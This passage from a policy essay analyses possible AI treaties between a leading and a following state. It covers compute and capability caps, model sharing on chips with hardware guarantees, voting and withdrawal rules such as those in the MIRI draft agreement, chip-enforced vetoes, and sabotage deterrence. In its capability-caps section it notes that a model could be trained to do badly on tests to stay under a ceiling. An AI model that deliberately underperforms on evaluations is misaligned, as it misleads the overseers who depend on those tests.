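A state could obey a training cap and still use its extra chips to run AI systems that search for better algorithms. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting this by capping all the compute in a state's data centres, whatever it is for.

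Such a cap would slow a compounding lead, but it would also restrict ordinary services, from office software to medical research. The leader would lose more because it has more customers and more chips on order. A follower with a weak chip industry might lose almost nothing for several years, since it couldn't have reached the cap.

Compliance would be easier to check than under a training cap, because inspectors could count chips without knowing what the chips were being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten think members could track new chips from the factory even if the threshold were low, since so few companies can make them. Chips already in use would be harder to track. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The rest include some attributed to China as a whole, and between hundreds of thousands and millions with no known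 owner. A state that did not declare a large stockpile would start the agreement with an advantage.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research on making AI more capable to 15% of a company's compute, without restricting the compute that serves customers. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year if it began in January 2027, and they want to use that year to set up something more durable.

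Larsen and Dean designed the cap to slow AI down, not to balance power between two states. A leader with five times as many chips would still have five times as much compute for research, which should make the cap easier for the leader to accept and less attractive to the follower. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is harder than counting chips.

### Caps on measured capability

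A treaty could instead prohibit models that score above a set level on tests of abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or copying themselves. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken this kind of limit, because it would apply however little compute a model had needed. A follower could reach the limit and match the quality of the leader's models. The leader would lose its advantage in quality but could still run many more copies.

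Capability is hard to measure well enough to put in a treaty. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

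Testing finished models avoids that gap but creates others. A developer could stay under the ceiling by training its model to do badly on the tests. Aarne and Petrie say the tests would have to withstand deliberate cheating, and Finke finds that nobody has specified capability levels robustly enough for that. METR reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Tests also come after training, when the state already has the model. For now, a cap on capability fits the purpose of a treaty better than a cap on compute, but it would be much harder to enforce.

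### Sharing models or research

If the leader gave the follower access to its best models, the two could have AI of similar quality without either having to stop. The leader would still control training and could charge a market price. The follower would save the cost of competing but would rely on its rival for every new model.

If the follower used the models over the internet, the leader could monitor its use and cut it off. Aarne and Petrie's alternative depends on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A chip with these guarantees would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure next to a second processor, which could report what the chip had done or stop it from doing anything prohibited. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the same series, describes how the follower could run the leader's model on such chips in its own data centres. The follower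 could use the model in private without the leader being able to take it back, but couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards.

The technology is not ready for this. States would first have to agree on a design, watch the factories that made it, and deal with the millions of existing chips that lack it. If they distrusted each other's processors, they could fit each device with one from each side and let it run only when both agreed. They would also need to check for sabotage. Aarne and Petrie calculate that taking apart one device in every thousand would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. That may be enough to enforce a limit on training, since a cheat would need many compromised chips. But a thief might need only one to steal the leader's model.

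Even with perfect hardware, the follower couldn't be sure it had received the best model, because the leader could keep a stronger one for its own researchers. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which chips would not run a new model until its developer had shared it, but they think this would be hard to arrange without a trusted third party to hold the model.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI's benefits in negotiations, suggests that the leader could offer only older models, such as those one to three generations behind, or narrow ones for uses such as health care. These might appeal to most countries but would be worth less to China, whose companies are only about seven months behind the American frontier by Finke's figure.

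*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China in 2029. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. They then advance slowly together and don't build superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, and the group says it doesn't expect events to go this way. Public research would make it harder to hide a dangerous project or pull far ahead in secret, but anyone with enough unmonitored chips could use the published methods.

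The critique *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that China would like this deal because it offers access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, and that Washington would reject it for the same reasons. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Both halves of the objection have some support. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China's government. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that makes it permanently second. They propose that the United States threaten to restrict trade as well as offer a mutual slowdown.

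### An example with two blocs

Suppose the leading bloc has 100 units of compute, the following bloc has 20, and both start with equally good algorithms. These numbers are invented.

If the leading state is at 100 and the follower is at 20, a freeze would hold them at those levels. The leader would give up only future growth, while the follower would be stuck at a fifth of its rival's level and would probably object.

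An equal ceiling of 60 units would force the leader to switch off 40 and let the follower add 40. The leader would object, and the follower might be disappointed too if it couldn't make or buy that many chips. The leader could hand over its surplus, but it would then be arming its rival as well as limiting itself.

An agreement could fix the ratio between the leader and the follower at 5 to 1, which would let both grow at the same rate, and require the leader to let the follower run the leader's best models. Each side would get something it wants, but the follower would object to a term letting the leader withdraw access, and the leader might object to leaving that term out.

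The table shows each bloc's position after two years, assuming the follower has reached 60 under the equal ceiling and both blocs have doubled their compute under the ratio. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. The leader's figure comes first.

| Term | Compute | Effective compute if both sides' algorithms improve threefold a year | Effective compute if the leader's improve fourfold and the follower's threefold |
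|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 and 20 | 900 and 180 | 1,600 and 180 |
| Equal ceiling | 60 and 60 | 540 and 540 | 960 and 540 |
| Fixed ratio, without access to the leader's models | 200 and 40 | 1,800 and 360 | 3,200 and 360 |

If algorithms improve at the same rate on both sides, each term keeps the balance it started with, but none of them holds AI back for long. After two years of a freeze, the follower has almost twice the effective compute that the leader had at the beginning. If AI became dangerous at an effective compute of 500, the leader would reach that level in about a year and a half under the freeze, and both sides would reach it in just under two years under the equal ceiling.

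Uneven progress upsets the balance too. When the leader's algorithms improve faster, the freeze turns a lead of 5 to 1 into almost 9 to 1, and the equal ceiling no longer keeps the two sides equal. If the follower's algorithms improved fourfold instead, the follower would overtake the leader under the equal ceiling, 960 to 540. Members could lower the ceiling to offset faster algorithms, but a single ceiling can't correct a difference between the two sides.

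The leader may well improve faster under a freeze, since it would have more compute for research. Some algorithms also help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that over a decade, efficiency rose about 3,360-fold (about 2.2-fold a year) for large training runs, but perhaps only 20-fold (about 1.35-fold a year) for tiny ones of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The difference between two major powers would be much smaller, because both train large models.

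Shared access is the only one of these terms that makes up for uneven algorithms. As long as the follower can run the leader's models, its AI is as good as the leader's, but it has a fifth as much compute to run it on. If the leader cut off access after two years, the follower would have to return to its own models and would be about nine times behind.

### Sharing benefits without sharing power

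*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits, such as money or a new medicine, from sharing power, such as unmonitored access to the best models or a real say in how the leader develops them. Sharing power changes the relationship between giver and receiver, while sharing benefits leaves it roughly as it was. The two overlap, because a large enough payment also makes the receiver stronger if the leader can't take it back.

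The leader would rather share benefits, for example by promising the follower a fixed share of the profits from AI while keeping its own technological lead. The follower could easily see whether the money arrived, but it would have trouble checking the profits, which companies can shift between countries and years. The payments also wouldn't make the follower any safer. According to the essay, benefits alone would probably not persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, since the United States could later break its promise and keep the technology.

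A reward can also undo the balance the agreement was supposed to keep. In the example of two blocs, suppose the leader pays the follower to accept a 5 to 1 ratio, and the follower spends the money on ten more units of compute. The ratio is now 3.3 to 1. The treaty could forbid this, but then the money would be worth less to a government that hoped to become stronger. If the leader instead pays in cheap access to its models and the follower closes its own laboratories, the follower becomes more dependent each year and less able to object if the terms get worse.

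*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a deal in which the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains if they reach superintelligence first. A state might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. The paper explains that such a deal would have to come early, because once one side has won, it has no reason to share.

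The promise would be hard to believe, as the American one was in 1946, because a state with superintelligence might be able to break any agreement with few consequences. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps. For example, China could halt its most advanced projects without dismantling them, so that it could restart them if the United States stopped paying. Each state could also place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke the deal. According to the essay, though, such methods may stop working as one state approaches a decisive advantage.

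### A joint project

States could move all frontier development into a single joint project instead of limiting each other's projects. The leader would share the cost and no longer have to race, but it would give up sole control of its best technology. The follower would gain a say in running the project, access to the models and knowledge of the research. Members could see what happened inside the project without special inspections, but they would still have to make sure that nobody was running another one elsewhere.

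*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a smaller version, in which the United States works with its companies and allies. The United States would get access to their money and resources, but it would have to share decisions and benefits with them and protect more people and places from spies. Sharing decisions could also lead to gridlock, or let the partners outvote the American government on its own project.

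An allied project might balance power among its members, but it would not reassure China. According to the paper, a rival that couldn't win the race would have three choices: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten increasingly forceful action. A project that included China would avoid forcing that choice on it, but would carry a greater risk. If the project broke down, Chinese scientists would take home what they had learned, and the United States couldn't get that knowledge back.

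Finke also doubts that states would want to create such a project, because it could become powerful compared with any one of them. Some proposals would keep limits on AI in place until a global project existed. If that project needed a particular country's participation, the country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join, and a follower that benefited from the limits might do so.

### Limits on military build-up

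States could also agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size instead of restricting AI itself. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a promise not to build huge numbers of drones. The leader in AI could continue its research and sell its products, and the follower would have some assurance that better AI wouldn't soon lead to a larger army on its border. New factories, ships and aircraft are fairly easy to see, so the two sides might not need special technology to check compliance.

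This would protect the follower only if the leader had to build new equipment to benefit from its AI, and it might not have to. Better AI could help existing forces through cyberattacks, planning or persuasion, none of which would show up in a count of drones. A state could also build a large civilian fleet and quickly convert it to military use. And if the leader's economy and technology kept pulling ahead, it could expand its forces much faster than its rival as soon as the agreement ended.

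### The narrower promise and its risks

A sovereignty guarantee would permit that kind of growth as long as the leader didn't use it to threaten others. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, the leader would promise not to develop anything that would undermine another state's nuclear deterrent, such as a highly advanced missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did something similar. But nobody can list all the weapons that a much more advanced AI might invent, and checking for them could mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

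The leader could instead promise not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons, which would also protect countries without nuclear arms. Aarne and Petrie imagine drones whose AI can distinguish attack from defence and verifiably refuses to attack. They call this one of their most speculative ideas. Attack and defence are also hard to tell apart, since a government may describe a strike on an enemy's missile bases as defensive.

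Their main warning to followers is against accepting a ban on only the threats they can foresee and letting the leader continue with everything else. By the time an unforeseen threat appeared, the leader could be so far ahead in technology and wealth that a follower would have little to bargain with. If the leader's algorithms improved fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, a lead of 5 to 1 would grow to 21 to 1 in five years, even if neither added a chip. A nuclear-armed follower could still threaten to use its weapons, but its position would be weaker than when it signed.

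Aarne and Petrie therefore expect followers to push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while their economic and military strength still gives them leverage. A leader also has an incentive to work out how to make a sovereignty guarantee believable, because it has little else to offer a worried rival without giving up its lead.

Negotiators could try to combine the two in a treaty that starts with the narrower promise and requires caps or shared access once the gap reaches an agreed size. The follower would then have a right to better terms before it became too weak to demand them. But the two governments would have to agree on how to measure the gap, and the leader would have to start making concessions just as it became strong enough to refuse.

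## Votes, withdrawal and enforcement among unequal members

A leader's promise of later concessions is worth more if the other members can hold it to that promise. Whether they can depends largely on the treaty's procedures, which determine when it takes effect, who can change it, how a member leaves, and what the others can do if one cheats.

### When a treaty takes effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. All of them took part in the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power plants or research reactors. The rule protects each of the 44 from having to give up tests while another listed state can still conduct them. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel. India refused to sign, objecting that the rule put pressure on it to join.

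The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force. By the end of 2025, 178 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Formally, North Korea has as much power to hold up the treaty as the United States. Each holdout can also excuse its delay by pointing to the other eight.

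Other treaties have had easier conditions for taking effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had to be ratified by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states, so no single non-nuclear state could block it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including enough industrialised countries to cover 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which produced about 17% of those emissions. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

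An AI treaty could count compute in the same way. Segal's 2025 figures give the United States 75% of the world's compute and China 15%. If a treaty required ratification by states with 88% of the total, it could take effect with those two alone, but not if either stayed out. If it required 95%, the remaining countries could also block it by acting together. Negotiators would have to fix the shares at a past date, as Kyoto did, or a country could gain or lose its veto while others were still ratifying.

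### Three ways to vote

The International Monetary Fund gives its members votes roughly in line with their economic weight. The United States has about 16.5%, and major decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. Weighted votes can fall behind the power they are supposed to reflect. In 2010 the members agreed to give China and other growing economies a larger share, but the US Congress took five years to approve the change, which delayed it until 2016. China still has only about 6% of the votes, though it produces roughly a sixth of the world's output.

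Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw its troops from Ukraine. In 1946, Baruch had wanted to rule out vetoes over punishments for violating atomic controls, but the Soviet Union would not agree.

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has one vote at its conference, and a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance. In 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the inspectorate name those responsible for chemical attacks, despite Russia's objections. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Equal votes let weaker states overrule a stronger one, but neither decision forced Russia or Syria to change its policy.

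If an AI treaty had allocated votes by compute in 2025, the United States could have passed most decisions alone. China would presumably want a veto, and countries without frontier AI would want equal votes.

### A treaty run by two states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how great-power vetoes might work in an AI treaty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction.

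Besides its caps on new training runs, the draft would ban further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The two countries would decide by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections and adjusts the limits. The head of that body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The two could also amend the agreement on their own. The agreement's other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years,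 but they would have no vote.

The United States and China would also control individual projects. A laboratory in Brazil that wanted to train a model above the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse. The laboratory would also have to show the technical body its code and data, and use only methods from an approved list.

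The council's veto also extends to inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The draft instead requires the council's consensus before any challenge inspection. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of its own sites, while Brazil could not. Both countries with a veto could still gather information with their own satellites and spies.

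Countries that stayed out could expect members to refuse them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If there were credible evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence, they could also face "protective actions" such as cyberattacks, chip seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes. Members could face these actions too, and would promise not to retaliate if another member acted within the rules.

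A third state might accept these terms because it has no frontier project to give up. It could buy chips and keep using existing AI under supervision, and it would get limits on American and Chinese AI that it could not impose alone. The MIRI researchers expect nearly all countries to follow if the two powers lead. The two powers would have a strong form of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, because states that stayed out would lose access to chips and might even be attacked.

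A government that joined would be agreeing to whatever the United States and China later decided. The non-nuclear states at least won changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they joined. The Netherlands would also give up its main source of influence over AI, because ASML could sell a machine to another member only if both the United States and China agreed. The Dutch government could reasonably ask for a seat on the council in return. The draft allows for new council members with leverage over AI, but each would add another veto, making the limits harder to update.

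The draft proposes an arrangement for Taiwan like the one that already covers its nuclear material. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Vetoes built into chips

A leading state could ignore a vote it lost, but would find it harder to ignore rules enforced by its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with hardware-enabled guarantees could enforce a veto. In one version, a chip would stop working unless someone renewed its operating licence, a signed digital permission. In another, chips would accept new rules only after a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, had all signed them with secret cryptographic keys. The rules would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using old ones.

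A follower with one of these keys would have leverage. It could refuse to sign a higher training cap until the leader shared its models, and the leader's chips would keep enforcing the old cap. But once the rules expired, that refusal would shut down everyone's chips. If the leader had 100 units of compute and the follower had 20, the leader would lose five times as much compute. A member that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could do even more damage by refusing to sign, because its chips would keep working while its rivals' stopped.

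To reduce this danger, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the existing rules when the whole group can't agree on new ones. The table shows how this would work with three approvers.

| Signatures needed to extend the rules | Who can force a shutdown | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Any one approver | One can hold the others hostage |
| Two | Any two approvers | Two can make demands of the third |
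| One | Only all three together | One can agree to stricter rules but secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones |

The approvers could also adopt new rules by a large majority instead of unanimously. If a rule needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it alone, not the 33 that Aarne and Petrie's formula gives. A major state with fewer than 34 votes would worry that the others might, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly its own companies use, so it would probably insist on a veto. Small states could share one approver's key, though they would then have to agree among themselves.

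Chips could also fall back on a basic set of rules that allowed ordinary services but no frontier research. A veto would then stop AI progress without shutting down hospital software, which would make the threat less destructive and perhaps more believable. Aarne and Petrie think such rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

Under one proposal, an operating licence could require a signature from just one of several major states. A small country would lose the use of its chips only if all of those states refused to sign. This would protect it from one hostile power, but not from the United States and China acting together.

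### Ending the limits

Finke compares seven ways to decide when a treaty should relax its limits and judges them on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether AI has become safe enough to develop. Verifiability means members can tell when it has been met. Sovereignty is a government's freedom to change its mind, and precedent is success in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
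|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members write the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

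No condition for lifting the limits is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI is any safer, while experts could argue for years over whether safety research had succeeded. Some conditions are also open to abuse. For example, a state that wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an AI incident.

Finke expects a larger lead to make negotiators favour accuracy over verifiability and precedent, assuming that the leading state cares most about reducing the danger. Presumably a state that is far ahead can risk a long argument over whether AI is safe. If the lead is small, either side might use such an argument as cover to restart first, so both would have more reason to want a date that nobody can dispute.

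A leader that cared more about staying ahead might instead prefer limits that end on a fixed date, because its larger stock of chips would let it move fastest afterwards. A follower building up its own chip industry would want the limits to last until it had caught up.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would favour whichever state most wanted the limits to end, because it could refuse an extension. The MIRI draft has no end date and requires both powers to agree before loosening anything, which favours a state that wants to keep the limits. A follower might use a five-year deadline to ask for better terms, as the non-nuclear states could have done in 1995, but only if the leader wanted the agreement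 to continue.

### Leaving early

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke's example is a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have just enough time to respond. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites required more notice.

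Under the MIRI draft, withdrawal would take 12 months, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would still face protective actions afterwards. These terms aim to prevent an exit like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the other members could hardly make the United States dismantle its data centres. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia responded by abandoning START II, a nuclear missile treaty that had never taken effect.

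To make it harder for a great power to leave, the MIRI researchers suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's computing clusters, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Those third countries would gain influence but would also become obvious targets in a crisis.

### Enforcing limits on a stronger member

The other members could respond to cheating by dropping their own limits, imposing sanctions or sabotaging the cheater's AI projects. How much they could achieve would depend on what they could withhold from the cheater or use to attack it.

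| Response | China against the United States | The Netherlands against either power | Norway against either power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop its own limits | Works if the United States would rather keep the agreement than race | Little effect, because it has no frontier project | Almost no effect |
| Sanctions | Some leverage, for example through rare earths | Strong leverage over chipmaking, but a high risk of retaliation | Very little leverage |
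| Sabotage | Possible, with a risk of nuclear war | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

China could drop its limits without anyone's permission, but a follower's threat to withdraw is weaker the further behind it is. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a leader with a 70% chance of winning would get a payoff of 0.945 from a race and 1 from the agreement, so it would lose 0.055 if the agreement collapsed. At even odds it would lose 0.325. A leader with an 80% chance would get 1.08 from the race and might welcome the collapse.

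Chips that enforce the treaty's rules could weaken the threat further. Under an agreement that relied only on monitoring, China could respond as soon as it discovered American cheating. Aarne and Petrie warn that if China's chips were locked, it might first have to work out how to unlock them, giving the United States time to build up its lead.

A weaker state can sometimes impose sanctions on a stronger one, as China has done with rare earths, but it would struggle to get an international body to order them. The United States could veto sanctions against itself in the Security Council, and could probably block them under the MIRI draft, whose council decides by consensus. Sanctions can also fail against weak states, as they did with North Korea's nuclear programme.

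### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that treaties will fail without the threat of force. They expect great powers to disable any rival project that might give its owner overwhelming power or escape control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

A state would start with spying. It might then secretly corrupt a training run, launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power, and then bomb the site or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think defence would be very difficult. No data centre above ground can currently withstand a hypersonic missile, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. They also want rivals to agree on the steps of escalation, refrain from fortifying data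 centres, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary data centre by mistake.

This would suit some states that trail in AI, because a state can threaten a rival's project even if it could never match it. Russia, for example, is a weak competitor in AI but has skilled hackers and a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that such a state might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

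Critics doubt that states could see when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a sabotage standoff is stable only if each side has enough visibility and can do enough damage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal admits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's clearest trigger is fully automated AI research, but David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, argues that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They add that deterrence can work without an exact red line, since nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

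Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from racing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The worked example partly supports this. If sabotage succeeds three times in four and only returns the leader to the balance it would have had under the agreement, racing is worth 1.02 to a leader with an 80% chance of winning, still slightly more than the agreement. But the advantage of racing has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.02, so losing a data centre could be enough to change the leader's mind. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a state determined to race would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

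The most serious doubt is whether any state would carry out the threat against a nuclear power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of Rehman's co-authors, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Secret sabotage is more plausible, because a government can do it without admitting it.

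Secret sabotage may also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles will remain, and the standoff will be dangerously unstable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to prevent conflict. This would protect American progress from disruption but also weaken one of the few threats that a follower can make on its own.
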